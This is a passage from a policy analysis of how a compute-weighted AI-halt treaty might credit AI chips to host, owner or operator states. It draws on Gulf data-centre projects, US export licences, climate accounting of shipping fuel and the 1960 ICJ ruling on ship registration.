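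In 1996, the UN climate secretariat considered a similar option for the emissions from traded electricity. Under this "bilateral agreement option" (UNFCCC 1996), a country that imported electricity made from fossil fuels would add the emissions to its own total, and the exporter would subtract them. The secretariat pointed out that if both countries agreed on the amount, their combined total shouldn't change. An unchanged total is much less reassuring for votes than for emissions, because the climate isn't affected by which country reports the emissions, while moving 67 units from one state to another can decide whether the halt ends.

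The agreement on conventional forces partly solved this problem by letting a state raise its ceiling only if one or more others lowered theirs by the same amount. The state also had to give everyone at least 90 days' notice. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia used the negotiations to transfer its entitlement to 385 weapons to Kazakhstan. After that, a state could raise its national ceiling for tanks over five years by up to 40 tanks or 20% of the ceiling, whichever was greater, but by no more than 150 without every other state's consent.

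A compute treaty could cap transfers in the same way. If no state could gain more than 50 units without everyone's consent, the deal with the Gulf state would leave the United States at 650, short of two-thirds. The cap would have to cover all of a state's deals together, or the United States could get the 17 units it still needed from another host.

The treaty would still have to choose between host and owner, if only as a starting point, because it needs a default in case the two governments can't agree. If the default favours the host, the Gulf state has votes to bargain with. If it favours the owner, the United States already has the votes and little reason to negotiate.

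### Ship and aircraft fuel

Climate negotiators faced a similar problem with fuel used in international transport. A ship can burn fuel bought in one country while sailing between two others, under the flag of a fourth. In 1990, international shipping and aviation each produced about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Countries reported these emissions separately from their national totals.

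In June 1996, UNFCCC's *Possible revisions to the guidelines for the preparation of national communications* listed eight ways to handle these emissions. The aim was to avoid double counting and gaps. The secretariat suggested questions for judging each option, starting with whether a state could control the emissions credited to it.

Several options resemble the rules for compute. The last column gives objections from the secretariat's companion paper:

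| Emissions credited to | Nearest rule for compute | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Country where the fuel is sold | Origin of the chips | Ships and aircraft can refuel elsewhere |
| Nationality of the carrier | Nationality of the owner | Some carriers' ships rarely visit their home country |
| Country of registration | Place of incorporation | The country often has little responsibility for how its ships operate |
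| Countries of departure and arrival, possibly shared | Split between two states | No method existed for calculating the shares |
| Country where the emissions occur | Location of the chips | Emissions over international waters would be left out |

Registration and ownership differed widely. According to UNFCCC (1996), Panama had 15% of the world's cargo tonnage by registration in 1995 and Liberia had 13.5%. Greece led by ownership in 1992 with 14.8%, followed by Japan with 13.3%, and neither Panama nor Liberia was among the 19 countries listed.

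Almost all data centres are on some state's territory, so the objection to counting emissions where they occur doesn't apply to compute. The objections to counting by registration still apply. A state that let companies register easily could gain votes for chips it had no say over, just as Panama would have been assigned the emissions of ships it didn't run.

### Why no option won

In December 1996, a subsidiary body of the climate convention kept five allocation options for further work: place of sale, the carrier's nationality or registration, the vessel's route, the route of its passengers or cargo, and no allocation (UNFCCC 1996). The United States and New Zealand had wanted a shorter list, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (1996). A group of small island states asked the body not to make "no allocation" a priority. After the EU objected, the final text said only that the option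 should be considered.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 didn't settle the matter either. It required industrialised countries to work through the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. *National allocation of international aviation and marine* (2000), a Dutch study by CE Delft, later estimated each country's share under all eight options, but it was meant to compare the numbers rather than judge which option was feasible.

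Countries had very different interests. Fuel sold in the Netherlands for international transport produced emissions equal to 24% of the country's national carbon dioxide emissions, while the equivalent figure for the United States was less than 1%. Counting these emissions by place of sale would have greatly raised the total for a country with a large port, even if most of the ships and cargo were foreign.

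Even EU governments disagreed about how to allocate emissions from international aviation and shipping. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* describes a December 2002 survey in which the European Commission ranked place of sale first for aircraft and the route first for ships. Spain's first choice for aircraft was the airline's nationality, while Austria wanted to allocate emissions to companies instead of countries. The other four governments that replied gave no ranking. All these views were preliminary, and seven replies are too few to represent the EU.

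Every practical way of dividing aviation emissions among countries also had a flaw. The data for counting by where fuel was sold already existed, but airlines could take on extra fuel where it was cheap. Airlines might respond to a nationality rule by changing flags. Counting by route would have put more than a third of aviation emissions on developing countries, although many of the passengers came from rich ones. The EU thought it could take three to five years to set up data systems for any option other than place of sale.

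Postponing a decision was also easy, because reporting could continue without one. The EU hoped for agreement by 2005, but UNFCCC reports that consultations in November 2006 and December 2007 ended without agreement. "No allocation" lasted because it was already in place, not because anyone had shown it to be the best option.

Compute negotiators would have less freedom to wait, since a weighted vote can't happen until somebody has set the weights. States would also compete for votes, whereas they tried to avoid having emissions counted against them. Leaving fuel out of national totals spared everyone a burden, but leaving offshore compute out of the vote would reduce the voting weight of its hosts and owners.

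### Leaving chips out of the vote

If the 155 offshore units in the ledger are credited to no state, 845 remain. The United States has 600 of them, or 71%, and can lift the halt alone. The Gulf state keeps only 2.4%. China's share rises to almost 18%, but China still can't block a decision.

The result changes if the treaty calculates the threshold from all 1,000 units, including those that carry no vote. The United States then needs 67 units from elsewhere. Either China, with 150, or the "others", with 75, could supply them, but the Gulf state, with 20, could not. Negotiators who agreed to exclude offshore compute would have to specify whether the threshold was a share of all compute or only of the compute that carried votes.

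Some people might go further and argue that private assets shouldn't earn any state a vote. On this view, a government that neither bought nor runs the chips has done little to deserve votes for them, and companies shouldn't be able to change the balance of political power by spending more. Forethought's planned AI project gives privately owned shares no votes, but it would build its own data centres, whereas a halt has to cover chips that companies already own. In the ledger, companies own all 600 units in the United States, so the country would have no votes under this rule. It could get them back by buying the chips and leasing them to the same companies, which would change little except who legally owns them.

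Leaving out only the offshore units is less drastic, but those units still matter to the halt. The world's AI compute is about 17.1 million H100e. If 15.5% of it were offshore, as in the ledger, that would be about 2.65 million, compared with the roughly 1.7 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The offshore chips would therefore be enough for frontier training if the halt didn't cover them. If it did, their hosts and owners would have to restrict valuable machines without getting any votes in return.

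Supporters of exclusion can answer that a state's duties don't have to match its votes. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for example, also binds parties that have no vote. Separating duties from votes works legally, but it may be hard to persuade the Gulf state to admit inspectors once its share has been cut from 10% to 2.4%.

The history of transport fuel gives another reason for caution. CE Delft later reported that industrialised countries had not succeeded in limiting emissions from international transport. That doesn't prove that leaving the emissions unallocated caused this failure. Transport & Environment (2009), a campaign group, also points to restrictions on taxing aviation fuel and governments' fear of putting their own industries at a disadvantage. But when something isn't allocated to any state, each state can more easily leave the problem to others.

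A treaty could reduce that risk by making both the host and the owner state responsible for each offshore chip, even if neither got a vote for it. Both would then have to report the chip and keep it out of banned training runs.

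## Who can command American-owned data centres in the Gulf

Making both the host and the owner state responsible for a data centre assumes that either could stop a training run there. The case for a location rule depends on the host's power over the site, and the case for an ownership rule on the owner state's power over the company. The Gulf is a good place to compare these powers because American companies are planning very large projects there, the United States has published many of its conditions for supplying the chips, and a war damaged several data centres there in 2026.

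In the invented ledger, American companies own 80% of the Gulf state's compute. In the real projects, American companies will use much of the new capacity, but Emirati and Saudi companies will often own the buildings, and probably many of the chips.

### What is running and what companies have announced

The largest project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi. At launch, the plan was for the Emirati AI company G42 to build it and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. Reuters reports in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* that the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother, controls G42.

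By August 2026, G42's subsidiary Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings, and one of its executives expected to hand capacity over to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). But on 18 November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the cluster as under construction, so no capacity is confirmed to be running. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them, and it projects about 2.02 million H100e by early 2028. Stargate is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus, and the other 4 gigawatts are still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

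Microsoft's chips in the Emirates are a clearer example of American-owned compute. In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and that the United States had licensed another 60,400 A100-equivalents in September. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's peak speed, so the two batches come to about 26,000 H100e, or 0.15% of the world's AI compute. It isn't clear how many of the newly licensed chips are running. Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion* reports that the two companies have also announced a 200-megawatt expansion. Khazna will deliver it, and it should start coming online before the end of 2026.

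Saudi Arabia's main developer is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. By September 2026 its cloud service was running on Nvidia chips and it had a separate AMD system in production, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. No capacity figure for either seems to be public.

Humain's plans with American companies are much larger:

- In October 2026 it announced up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports. The first 14 megawatts were due by the end of the year. The other 70, of which 50 are for an unnamed American client, still depend on final agreements.
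- A venture with AMD and Cisco aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). Amazon also expects to open a Saudi cloud region by the end of 2026.
- Humain and xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in November 2025, and Humain later bought a $3 billion stake in xAI, according to Observer's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin Injects $3B Into Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

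The table gives the main roles. Where companies haven't named the chips' owner, it gives the likeliest one:

| Project | Building | Chips | Operator | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's expansion in the Emirates | Khazna (G42) | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers |
| Humain's cloud | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | Humain | Saudi government bodies and companies, foreign AI firms |
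| Humain and xAI | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear | xAI |

One more Saudi site has no American landlord or tenant, though its chips will probably be American. The infrastructure firm DataVolt is developing a campus with Humain at Oxagon on the Red Sea, and will own and operate it. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Nebius is based in Amsterdam and sells computing time to other companies, so even the user state might be hard to identify.

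### What the American licences allow

Companies generally need an American licence to send advanced AI chips to the Emirates. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since 10 July, exempts Emirati government agencies, the Abu Dhabi companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. The eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

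The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or get a new approval. The rule doesn't define "U.S. companies". The political economist June Park says in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) that it might mean moving their headquarters to the United States, coming under an American parent or changing their shareholders. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval rather than restructure the companies.

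The deadline falls long before Stargate's projected completion in 2028. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a shipment is exempt from licensing only if the final recipient and every end user in the Emirates are on the approved list. G42 would need a licence for later deliveries if its approval lapsed, but Oracle could still import chips for OpenAI without one. The partners therefore have a reason to assign more of the chips to American companies.

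The exemption doesn't remove the controls on how companies use the chips. A supplier still needs a licence if, for example, it knows that someone will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company's military-intelligence work. The November restrictions on serving Chinese companies apply in the Emirates too.

Microsoft got its earlier chips under individual licences with conditions on cybersecurity and national security. It also has a binding agreement with G42 that covers physical security, export controls and checks on customers. They drew up the agreement in consultation with the US and UAE governments, which gives each government some influence over how the companies run the sites.

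Saudi Arabia has no exemption like the Emirati one. In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for Humain and G42. According to Park, Humain's licence is easier to revoke because the United States can revoke it for a particular product or user. Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. That is more than eleven times the number approved for it.

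### Stargate UAE under each attribution rule

Suppose Stargate reaches 2.02 million H100e in early 2028. That is equal to almost 12% of the 17.1 million in the latest estimate of the world's AI compute. But if the world's total grew 3.3-fold in each of two years, it would reach about 186 million, and Stargate would have only about 1% of it. These are the states that would get that 1%:

| Attribution rule | If G42 owns the chips | If Oracle owns the chips |
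|---|---|---|
| Location | Emirates | Emirates |
| Nationality of the owner | Emirates | United States |
| Nationality of the designer | United States | United States |
| Place of manufacture | Mostly Taiwan | Mostly Taiwan |
| Nationality of the user | United States | United States |
| Half to host, half to owner | Emirates | Half each |
| Offshore chips left out | Emirates | Nobody |

If G42 owns the chips, Stargate isn't offshore compute, even though an American developer uses it and American companies run it. Splitting the credit between host and owner would then give the Emirates all of it, and excluding offshore chips wouldn't affect Stargate. If G42 then became an American company under the July rule, an ownership rule might move the whole 1% to the United States without anyone moving or selling a chip. States negotiating a treaty would have to decide whether to accept the US government's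 definition of an American company.

The user column is based on the assumption that votes go to the state of the company that chooses the training program. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI models. If the treaty counted those customers as users, the Emirates would get part of the credit under that rule too.

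The ledger may therefore credit too much of the Gulf's compute to American owners. Under the ownership rule, the United States would have the same narrow majority whether local companies owned the 80 units in question or Gulf investors held majority stakes in them.

### Legal orders, licences and spare parts

The American government could order Microsoft, OpenAI or Oracle to stop a training run in the Emirates, and the companies would have strong reasons to obey. No government is known to have ordered a company to stop a training run abroad, and the companies might challenge such an order in court.

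The Emirates could give a similar order to G42 and would probably face less resistance, since a senior member of the government controls the company. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain. Both governments can influence the landlord without relying on the courts, but neither could make OpenAI or xAI continue a run that the company's own management or the US government wanted to stop.

Withdrawing a licence works best before the chips arrive. In return for American chips and other technology, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States, according to Reuters. This is good evidence that threatening to cut off future supplies works on a country with large AI plans, but much weaker evidence that the United States could stop a computation on chips already installed there.

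Refusing to supply spare parts would take even longer to have an effect. The United States could require licences for replacement chips, and Nvidia or Cisco could stop supporting their equipment. But an owner that expected trouble could stockpile parts. Khazna kept building during the 2026 war partly because it had already stored hundreds of pieces of equipment on site. That equipment was for construction rather than chip repairs, but stockpiling would help with repairs too. A training run takes months, and a shortage of parts might take too long to stop one already under way.

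### Cutting the power or taking the building

The host government can act faster. State-backed companies plan the Emirates' power generation, transmission and much of the demand together, according to The National. Two of them, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres. The government could have the state-backed companies disconnect Stargate. Backup generators might keep the site running for a while, but the government could also block their fuel deliveries.

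No Gulf government is known to have cut power to a large AI cluster to stop what the cluster was doing. The main reason to think this would work is that the chips can't run without electricity. During the war, drone strikes on Amazon's Emirati data centres damaged the buildings and disrupted power delivery.

Police or soldiers could also occupy a site. As with power cuts, nobody seems to have tried this on a large AI data centre. When Spanish officials took over Barcelona Traction's subsidiaries, they gained power companies that could keep operating under new managers. A government that seized an AI cluster would gain the chips but might lack the passwords, the training code and the people who knew how to run it. Microsoft had nearly 100 engineers in the Emirates in 2025 who might be able to keep some services going, but their employer would want its data centre back.

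Saudi Arabia already owns Humain's cloud through its investment fund, so it would gain nothing by seizing it. The kingdom has more direct command over that cloud than the Emirates would have over a cluster run by OpenAI and Oracle.

### Controlling a cluster from abroad

The operator decides who can log in, which programs run and when the machines restart. At Stargate, OpenAI and Oracle are due to have that role, so the United States could stop work there through them without sending anyone to Abu Dhabi. Cloud companies can already move work between countries. Jesse Marks, who runs a research and advisory firm, says in EnterpriseAM that when an attack hits an Amazon data centre, the company can shift the affected services to another site, usually abroad. An operator that can do this in an emergency could probably also move work off a site on its government's orders.

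Emirati officials treat outside access as a security problem. In November 2026 the government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said that protection must cover "every vendor with remote access to its systems", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). A company can sell equipment to a data centre without operating it, so the remark doesn't show that an American company could shut down every data centre it supplies.

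The host could respond by cutting the network connections. That would end foreign control, and also OpenAI's run if its engineers were managing it from abroad. G42's staff might then erase the machines and install their own software, unless the chips or their management systems prevented it. That would give them a working cluster, but not necessarily OpenAI's model or the ability to train one as good.

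### The 2026 war

Iran doesn't host, own, supply or use the American data centres in the Gulf, but it has provided the clearest evidence that a state can stop one. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the Bahrain site had helped provide intelligence to the American military. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, when the company said it couldn't restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones.

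In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a potential target and included a map purporting to show its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Reuters' sources said in September that the UAE would probably spread the rest of the 5-gigawatt campus across several locations and was considering underground buildings and air defences. G42 said work was going as planned.

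Iran's attacks show a problem with giving states votes for the clusters they have the power to stop. On that principle alone, Iran could claim votes for every data centre within range of its missiles. A supporter of the location rule has to say that the host's power counts because it is lawful and because the treaty needs the host's cooperation. That reply is reasonable, but it bases the host's claim on more than command of the machines.

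The planned changes might also strengthen the Emirates' command of the data centres. A data centre inside a mountain, behind Emirati air defences, depends more on the local armed forces than one in an ordinary building. But spreading a cluster across several sites can reduce its training performance, so the Emirates might gain command of machines that are less useful for the training runs a halt would restrict.

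### Data centres under another country's law

Governments can also separate a data centre's location from the law that governs it. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft would let a foreign government have a data centre in the kingdom for its exclusive use, with privileges similar to an embassy's. It would also let approved operators run data centres under a foreign state's law, and let Saudi providers store foreign customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state. The draft's current status is unclear.

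Estonia already uses a version of the embassy idea. Since 2019 it has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's approval. So a host will sometimes give up access to a building on its own territory, but this case involves government records and two friendly European states. A host might be much less willing to do the same for a huge cluster that could train dangerous AI systems. Marks calls such an arrangement "a big ask" even for sensitive government work.

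A treaty that credits compute by location would have to specify whether that means the state whose territory the chips are on or the state whose law applies to them. If American law applied to all 80 American-owned units in the ledger's Gulf state, and the treaty credited them on that basis, the United States could lift the halt alone, although the Gulf state would still supply the land and electricity.

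Such an arrangement also weakens one of the best arguments for giving votes to hosts, which is that international inspectors need the host's permission to enter. At a site like Estonia's, they would need the foreign government's permission too. The host could still stop the machines from outside by cutting the power or the network, but it might not know what the machines were doing.

### Many states can stop a run, but few can start one

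This is analysis, not the position of any government. Suppose OpenAI wants to train a model at Stargate, on chips owned by G42. The run needs permission from both the United States and the Emirates. If the United States forbids it, OpenAI can't continue without breaking American law. If the Emirates objects, it can cut the site's power.

Other governments might have some influence too. Taiwan could block deliveries of new chips, so the partners also need its cooperation to expand the cluster, but it would have little hold over the chips already installed. The more states whose help a project needs, the easier it is to prevent.

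Humain differs from Stargate because it owns and runs its own cloud. Saudi Arabia could therefore probably start a training run on Humain's existing chips if it had a capable developer and Washington did no more than object. Microsoft's data centres are more like Stargate, because an American company controls the machines and the host state controls their surroundings.

When neither government can carry out a run without the other, there is no good reason to credit the whole cluster to either. One alternative is to split the credit equally. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing the gains from cooperation, gives equal shares to parties that can achieve nothing without each other. Two essential states would each get half, and three would each get a third, so governments would have an incentive to argue over who was essential.

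A right of consent, like the one Australia keeps over its uranium, avoids that argument. It also fits the power that the host and owner states have. The Emirates can stop a training run in Abu Dhabi but not one in Iowa, whereas a vote on the halt would affect both. Under a consent rule, even after states voted to lift the halt, nobody could resume frontier training at an offshore site until both its host and its owner state agreed.

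In the ledger, the United States could then resume training on its 600 domestic units after a vote to lift the halt, but it would need the Gulf state's agreement to use the 80 American-owned units there. The Gulf state wouldn't get 80 votes on what happens elsewhere, and the United States wouldn't get them either, because it can't run those machines without the Gulf state's electricity. States would still need a separate rule for weighting the vote to lift the halt.

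Stargate shows one difficulty with limiting consent to host and owner states. If G42 owns the chips, the Emirates is both host and owner, and the United States has no right of consent even though American companies run the cluster. The treaty would have to give the operator's state a right of consent as well. The United States would then have that right whether or not G42 became an American company, and the Emirates would keep its own right as host.

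## The 1960 shipping dispute over registration and real ownership

Whether Stargate's chips count as Emirati or American depends partly on whether inspectors accept the owner named on a formal record or look for whoever really controls the chips and profits from them. Shipping countries faced much the same choice in 1959, when they disagreed about which country each merchant ship belonged to. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) favored the formal record.

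The 1948 founding convention of what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO) created a Maritime Safety Committee with fourteen seats. It required at least eight of the members to be "the largest ship-owning nations" but did not define the phrase. Few governments owned large merchant fleets, so the phrase had to refer mainly to private ships, which could have an owner in one country and fly the flag of another.

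A ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and that country's law applies on board while the ship is on the high seas. Most big shipping countries registered only ships with a strong tie to their own nationals. Liberia and Panama had open registries, which accepted ships from owners of any nationality.

### The vote of January 1959

The organisation's Assembly first elected the committee on 15 January 1959. Delegates had a list of national fleets copied from Lloyd's Register, a British society that published details of the world's merchant ships every year. The list gave gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume rather than its weight, and nobody disputed the figures.

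Liberia and the United States proposed giving the eight seats automatically to the first eight countries on the list, but the Assembly rejected this by 17 votes to 11. It adopted a British plan to vote on the countries one at a time, in the order of the list, until eight of them had won a majority. The International Court of Justice later published the states' written statements, which give these results:

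| Country | Registered tonnage (millions) | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.59 | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 20.29 | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| Liberia | 10.08 | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Norway | 9.38 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Japan | 5.47 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 4.90 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 4.60 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Panama | 4.36 | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| France | 4.34 | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| West Germany | 4.08 | 23 | 2 | 3 |

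France and West Germany, ninth and tenth on the list, took the two seats that Liberia and Panama had expected. Panama led France by only 19,865 tons, about two average-sized ships on Liberia's register. The United States voted against both replacements, saying it did so only for legal consistency. Liberia declared the election void, and at its request the Assembly asked the Court whether the committee was lawful.

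### What the governments argued

Liberia and Panama said that registered tonnage was the only test. Liberia argued that it was objective, whereas the beneficial owners of ships held through companies were too hard to identify. The United States agreed. Its representative argued that the Assembly had no choice, because the convention referred to "the largest" nations and not "large" ones. He also thought it absurd to exclude two countries with 15% of the world's active fleet.

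Britain gave two reasons for leaving Liberia and Panama off the committee. Members needed expertise in safety at sea, which the two countries couldn't yet offer, and a nation counted as ship-owning only if its ships really belonged to it. But the British representative opposed examining shareholders' names and nationalities because that would be too complicated. Britain argued in its written statement that delegates could use their judgement when they voted, since people in shipping knew roughly who owned the Liberian and Panamanian fleets.

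The Netherlands compared registration laws and found that all eight elected countries required ownership by nationals before registering a ship, while Liberia and Panama required neither local owners nor local managers. The Dutch government accepted tonnage as a starting point but wanted to ignore any ship that lacked what the 1958 Convention on the High Seas called a "genuine link" to its flag.

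India, which had no open registry to defend, made the best practical case for Liberia and Panama. It argued that only the flag state can enforce safety rules on a ship on the high seas, whoever owns the ship or its cargo. If Liberia and Panama had no part in writing the rules, they might not adopt them, which would leave a large part of the world's fleet outside the system. India also objected that shareholders could change "at a moment's notice".

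Liberia accused the traditional maritime nations of trying to eliminate competition from newer fleets. The vote doesn't prove that this was their motive, but it shows the risk of letting states judge who really owns their competitors' property. A compute treaty would have the added difficulty that it couldn't settle such a dispute by weighted vote, because the states would be disagreeing about the weights.

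### Norway's formula

Norway proposed calculating the tonnage a country really owned by taking its registered tonnage, subtracting what foreigners owned, and adding what its nationals had registered elsewhere.

After all its corrections, Norway's method counts by owner, although it looks like a compromise between registration and ownership. In the invented ledger, with hosting in place of registration, it gives the Gulf state 20 units and the United States 755, the same as the ownership rule.

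By Liberia's own count, 514 ships totalling 6,076,030 tons were in the names of Liberian citizens or companies. That was about 55% of its fleet, and Liberia said it was enough for fifth place. So the basic formula of subtracting foreign-owned ships would not have cost Liberia its seat, as long as a company formed in Liberia counted as Liberian.

Norway's statement therefore included a further correction, without which Liberia would keep its seat. A company's ships should not count for the country where it was formed if it belonged entirely or overwhelmingly to nationals of other countries. Norway said it was common knowledge that most shipping companies in Liberia and Panama were of this kind, but gave no figures. It admitted that the corrections would depend largely on the Assembly's judgement rather than on arithmetic alone.

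A count of chips would have the same weak point, because the basic formula would miss any that American companies held through local subsidiaries.

### Why the Court chose registration

The Court advised by nine votes to five that the Assembly had broken the convention. The judges first considered whether the Assembly had any choice in the matter. They found that the drafters had meant the largest ship-owning nations to dominate the committee, and that a majority could defeat this purpose if it were free to decide that one of those nations lacked an interest in safety. Earlier drafts had used "selected" where the final text had "elected", but the judges gave the change little weight because nobody had discussed it.

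They then considered what "ship-owning" meant. It could refer to ships that a country's nationals beneficially owned or to ships on the country's register. The organisation had already used registered tonnage for other purposes:

- The convention couldn't take effect until seven of its members each had at least a million tons of shipping. When officials applied this test in 1958, nobody asked who owned the ships.
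- The Assembly had elected Japan and Italy to the organisation's Council because of the size of their fleets, using figures from the same list.
- Four days after voting down Liberia and Panama, the Assembly decided to base each member's contribution to the budget mainly on registered tonnage.

The budget decision was particularly awkward for the other side, because Liberia would have to pay as the third-largest shipping nation without getting the seat.

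The judges also thought the nationality of shareholders would be hard to find out and measure, and they quoted Britain's own remark about complication. Registered tonnage was "practical, certain and capable of easy application". Older safety treaties treated a ship as belonging to the country that registered it. Finally, the judges thought the committee's recommendations would achieve little without the cooperation of the states with jurisdiction over most of the world's ships. India had made a similar argument.

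The Court didn't decide whether Liberia had a genuine link with its ships, because it considered the question irrelevant once registration was the test. Ten years later, in the Barcelona Traction case, it again relied on a formal tie rather than the identity of the shareholders.

### The dissent on a genuine link

Only two of the five dissenting judges wrote opinions, and only one of them relied on a genuine link. Klaestad (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad*, argued that an election implies a choice, so the Assembly could decide which countries had an important interest in safety. He took no position on registration or ownership.

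Moreno Quintana (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana*, argued that registering ships was an administrative act, while owning a fleet was an economic reality that required a genuine link between the owner and the flag. He thought a flag should represent a country's economic independence, not the interests of foreign companies.

He based this on the 1958 convention, which wasn't yet in force, and he seems to have read too much into it. The convention requires a genuine link between the state and the ship, and in particular that the state exercise effective control over ships flying its flag. It doesn't require the owner to be a national of that state. Britain and the Netherlands had wanted wording that would let other countries refuse to recognise a flag without a genuine link, but governments adopted a weaker text.

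The difference matters for compute because Moreno Quintana's version favours the shareholders' state, while a test based on effective control might instead favour the host state or the operator's state.

### How the rules and the registers changed

The organisation followed the Court's advice and replaced the committee in 1961. It then moved away from the rule that had caused the dispute. An amendment adopted in 1965 enlarged the committee to sixteen members, eight of them from among the ten largest shipowning states. This gave the Assembly some choice again, since it could pass over two of the ten. A further amendment, adopted in 1974 and in force from 1978, opened the committee to every member of the organisation.

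A compute treaty couldn't settle such a dispute as easily. Adding seats for everyone leaves no state worse off on paper, but voting weights must add up to 100%, so raising one state's share lowers another's. The nearest equivalent would be to give every state the same vote, which would mean abandoning compute weighting.

Open registries kept growing. In 1959 the American representative put Liberia and Panama together at 15% of the world's active fleet. By 1995 they had 28.5% of cargo tonnage, in the figures the UN climate secretariat used for ship fuel. The two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, but the increase is large. The opinion probably had little to do with it, since owners change flags to save on taxes and crews, and those savings matter more to them than a country's seat on a committee.

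Even Norway later created a second register for foreign-owned ships managed by Norwegian companies. Its ordinary rules are still strict. *The Norwegian Maritime Code No. 39 of 24 June 1994 excerpts* (1994) requires Norwegians to hold at least six-tenths of a shipping partnership for its ships to count as Norwegian. A limited company needs its head office in Norway and a board made up mostly of Norwegians who live there.

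### Tonnage thresholds that move

Some shipping treaties take effect only when states with enough tonnage have joined. The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004, which is meant to stop ships from spreading marine species in their tanks, needed 30 states together holding 35% of the world's merchant tonnage. In late 2015, several new ratifications seemed to bring the total to about 35%, but when IMO recalculated it with current fleet figures, it was slightly too low. Finland joined in September 2016 and brought the total over the threshold, although its own fleet was a tiny part of the world's.

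The world's shipping fleet changes slowly compared with its stock of AI chips. Suppose states with 667 of the ledger's 1,000 units want to lift the halt. If their compute triples over the next year while everyone else's grows 3.3-fold, they will have 2,001 of about 3,100 units, or 64.6%, and will have fallen below two-thirds without any state changing sides. A treaty would need to name the date of the count and the source of the world total, or the losing side could demand a recount with newer figures.

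A fixed number avoids this problem, but it becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows. The Cape Town Agreement of 2012, on the safety of fishing vessels, needed 22 states with at least 3,600 larger vessels between them to take effect, according to PortNews. Norway alone had 242. A fixed threshold is fine for fishing boats, but if a compute treaty set its threshold at 667 units and the world's total grew 3.3-fold in a year, 667 units would then be only about 20% of the total.

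### Chips have no Lloyd's Register

The Court could call registered tonnage certain because a private society had already compiled a trusted list of ships. The list was made for merchants and insurers, who needed accurate information regardless of what happened at the Assembly. Chips have no public register that governments accept, so a treaty would have to create one.

Voting weights also need more accurate figures than committee seats do. Lloyd's 1958 tables listed 10.08 million tons for Liberia, while Liberia's own figure for the end of that year was 11.07 million. The gap of almost 10% didn't affect Liberia's rank, which was third either way. In a weighted vote, however, a 10% error in a large state's holdings could decide the result. Researchers' estimates of who owns AI chips are still too rough to be used the way the Lloyd's figures were.

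Real ownership may be easier to trace for chips than it was for ships. Liberia alone had 1,073 ships on its register, and anyone applying Norway's formula would have had to look behind the companies that owned them. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to five hyperscalers known to be American. The Court's practical objection is therefore much weaker for most chips, though it still applies to those owned through joint ventures and special-purpose companies.

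### Changing a flag and moving a data centre

A shipowner can change flags without changing the ship, its route or its crew, but a data centre can't move to another country. The location rule therefore offers most of the certainty of a ship register with less abuse, though companies could still choose where to put new chips.

A company's place of incorporation is much more like a ship's flag. If a treaty used it as the test of ownership, a small state with low fees and no data centres could invite chip owners to register there. In the ledger, that state could block any decision to lift the halt once owners with a total of 334 units had registered. A headquarters test is harder to exploit, although a company might move its managers and offices too if enough money depended on the vote.

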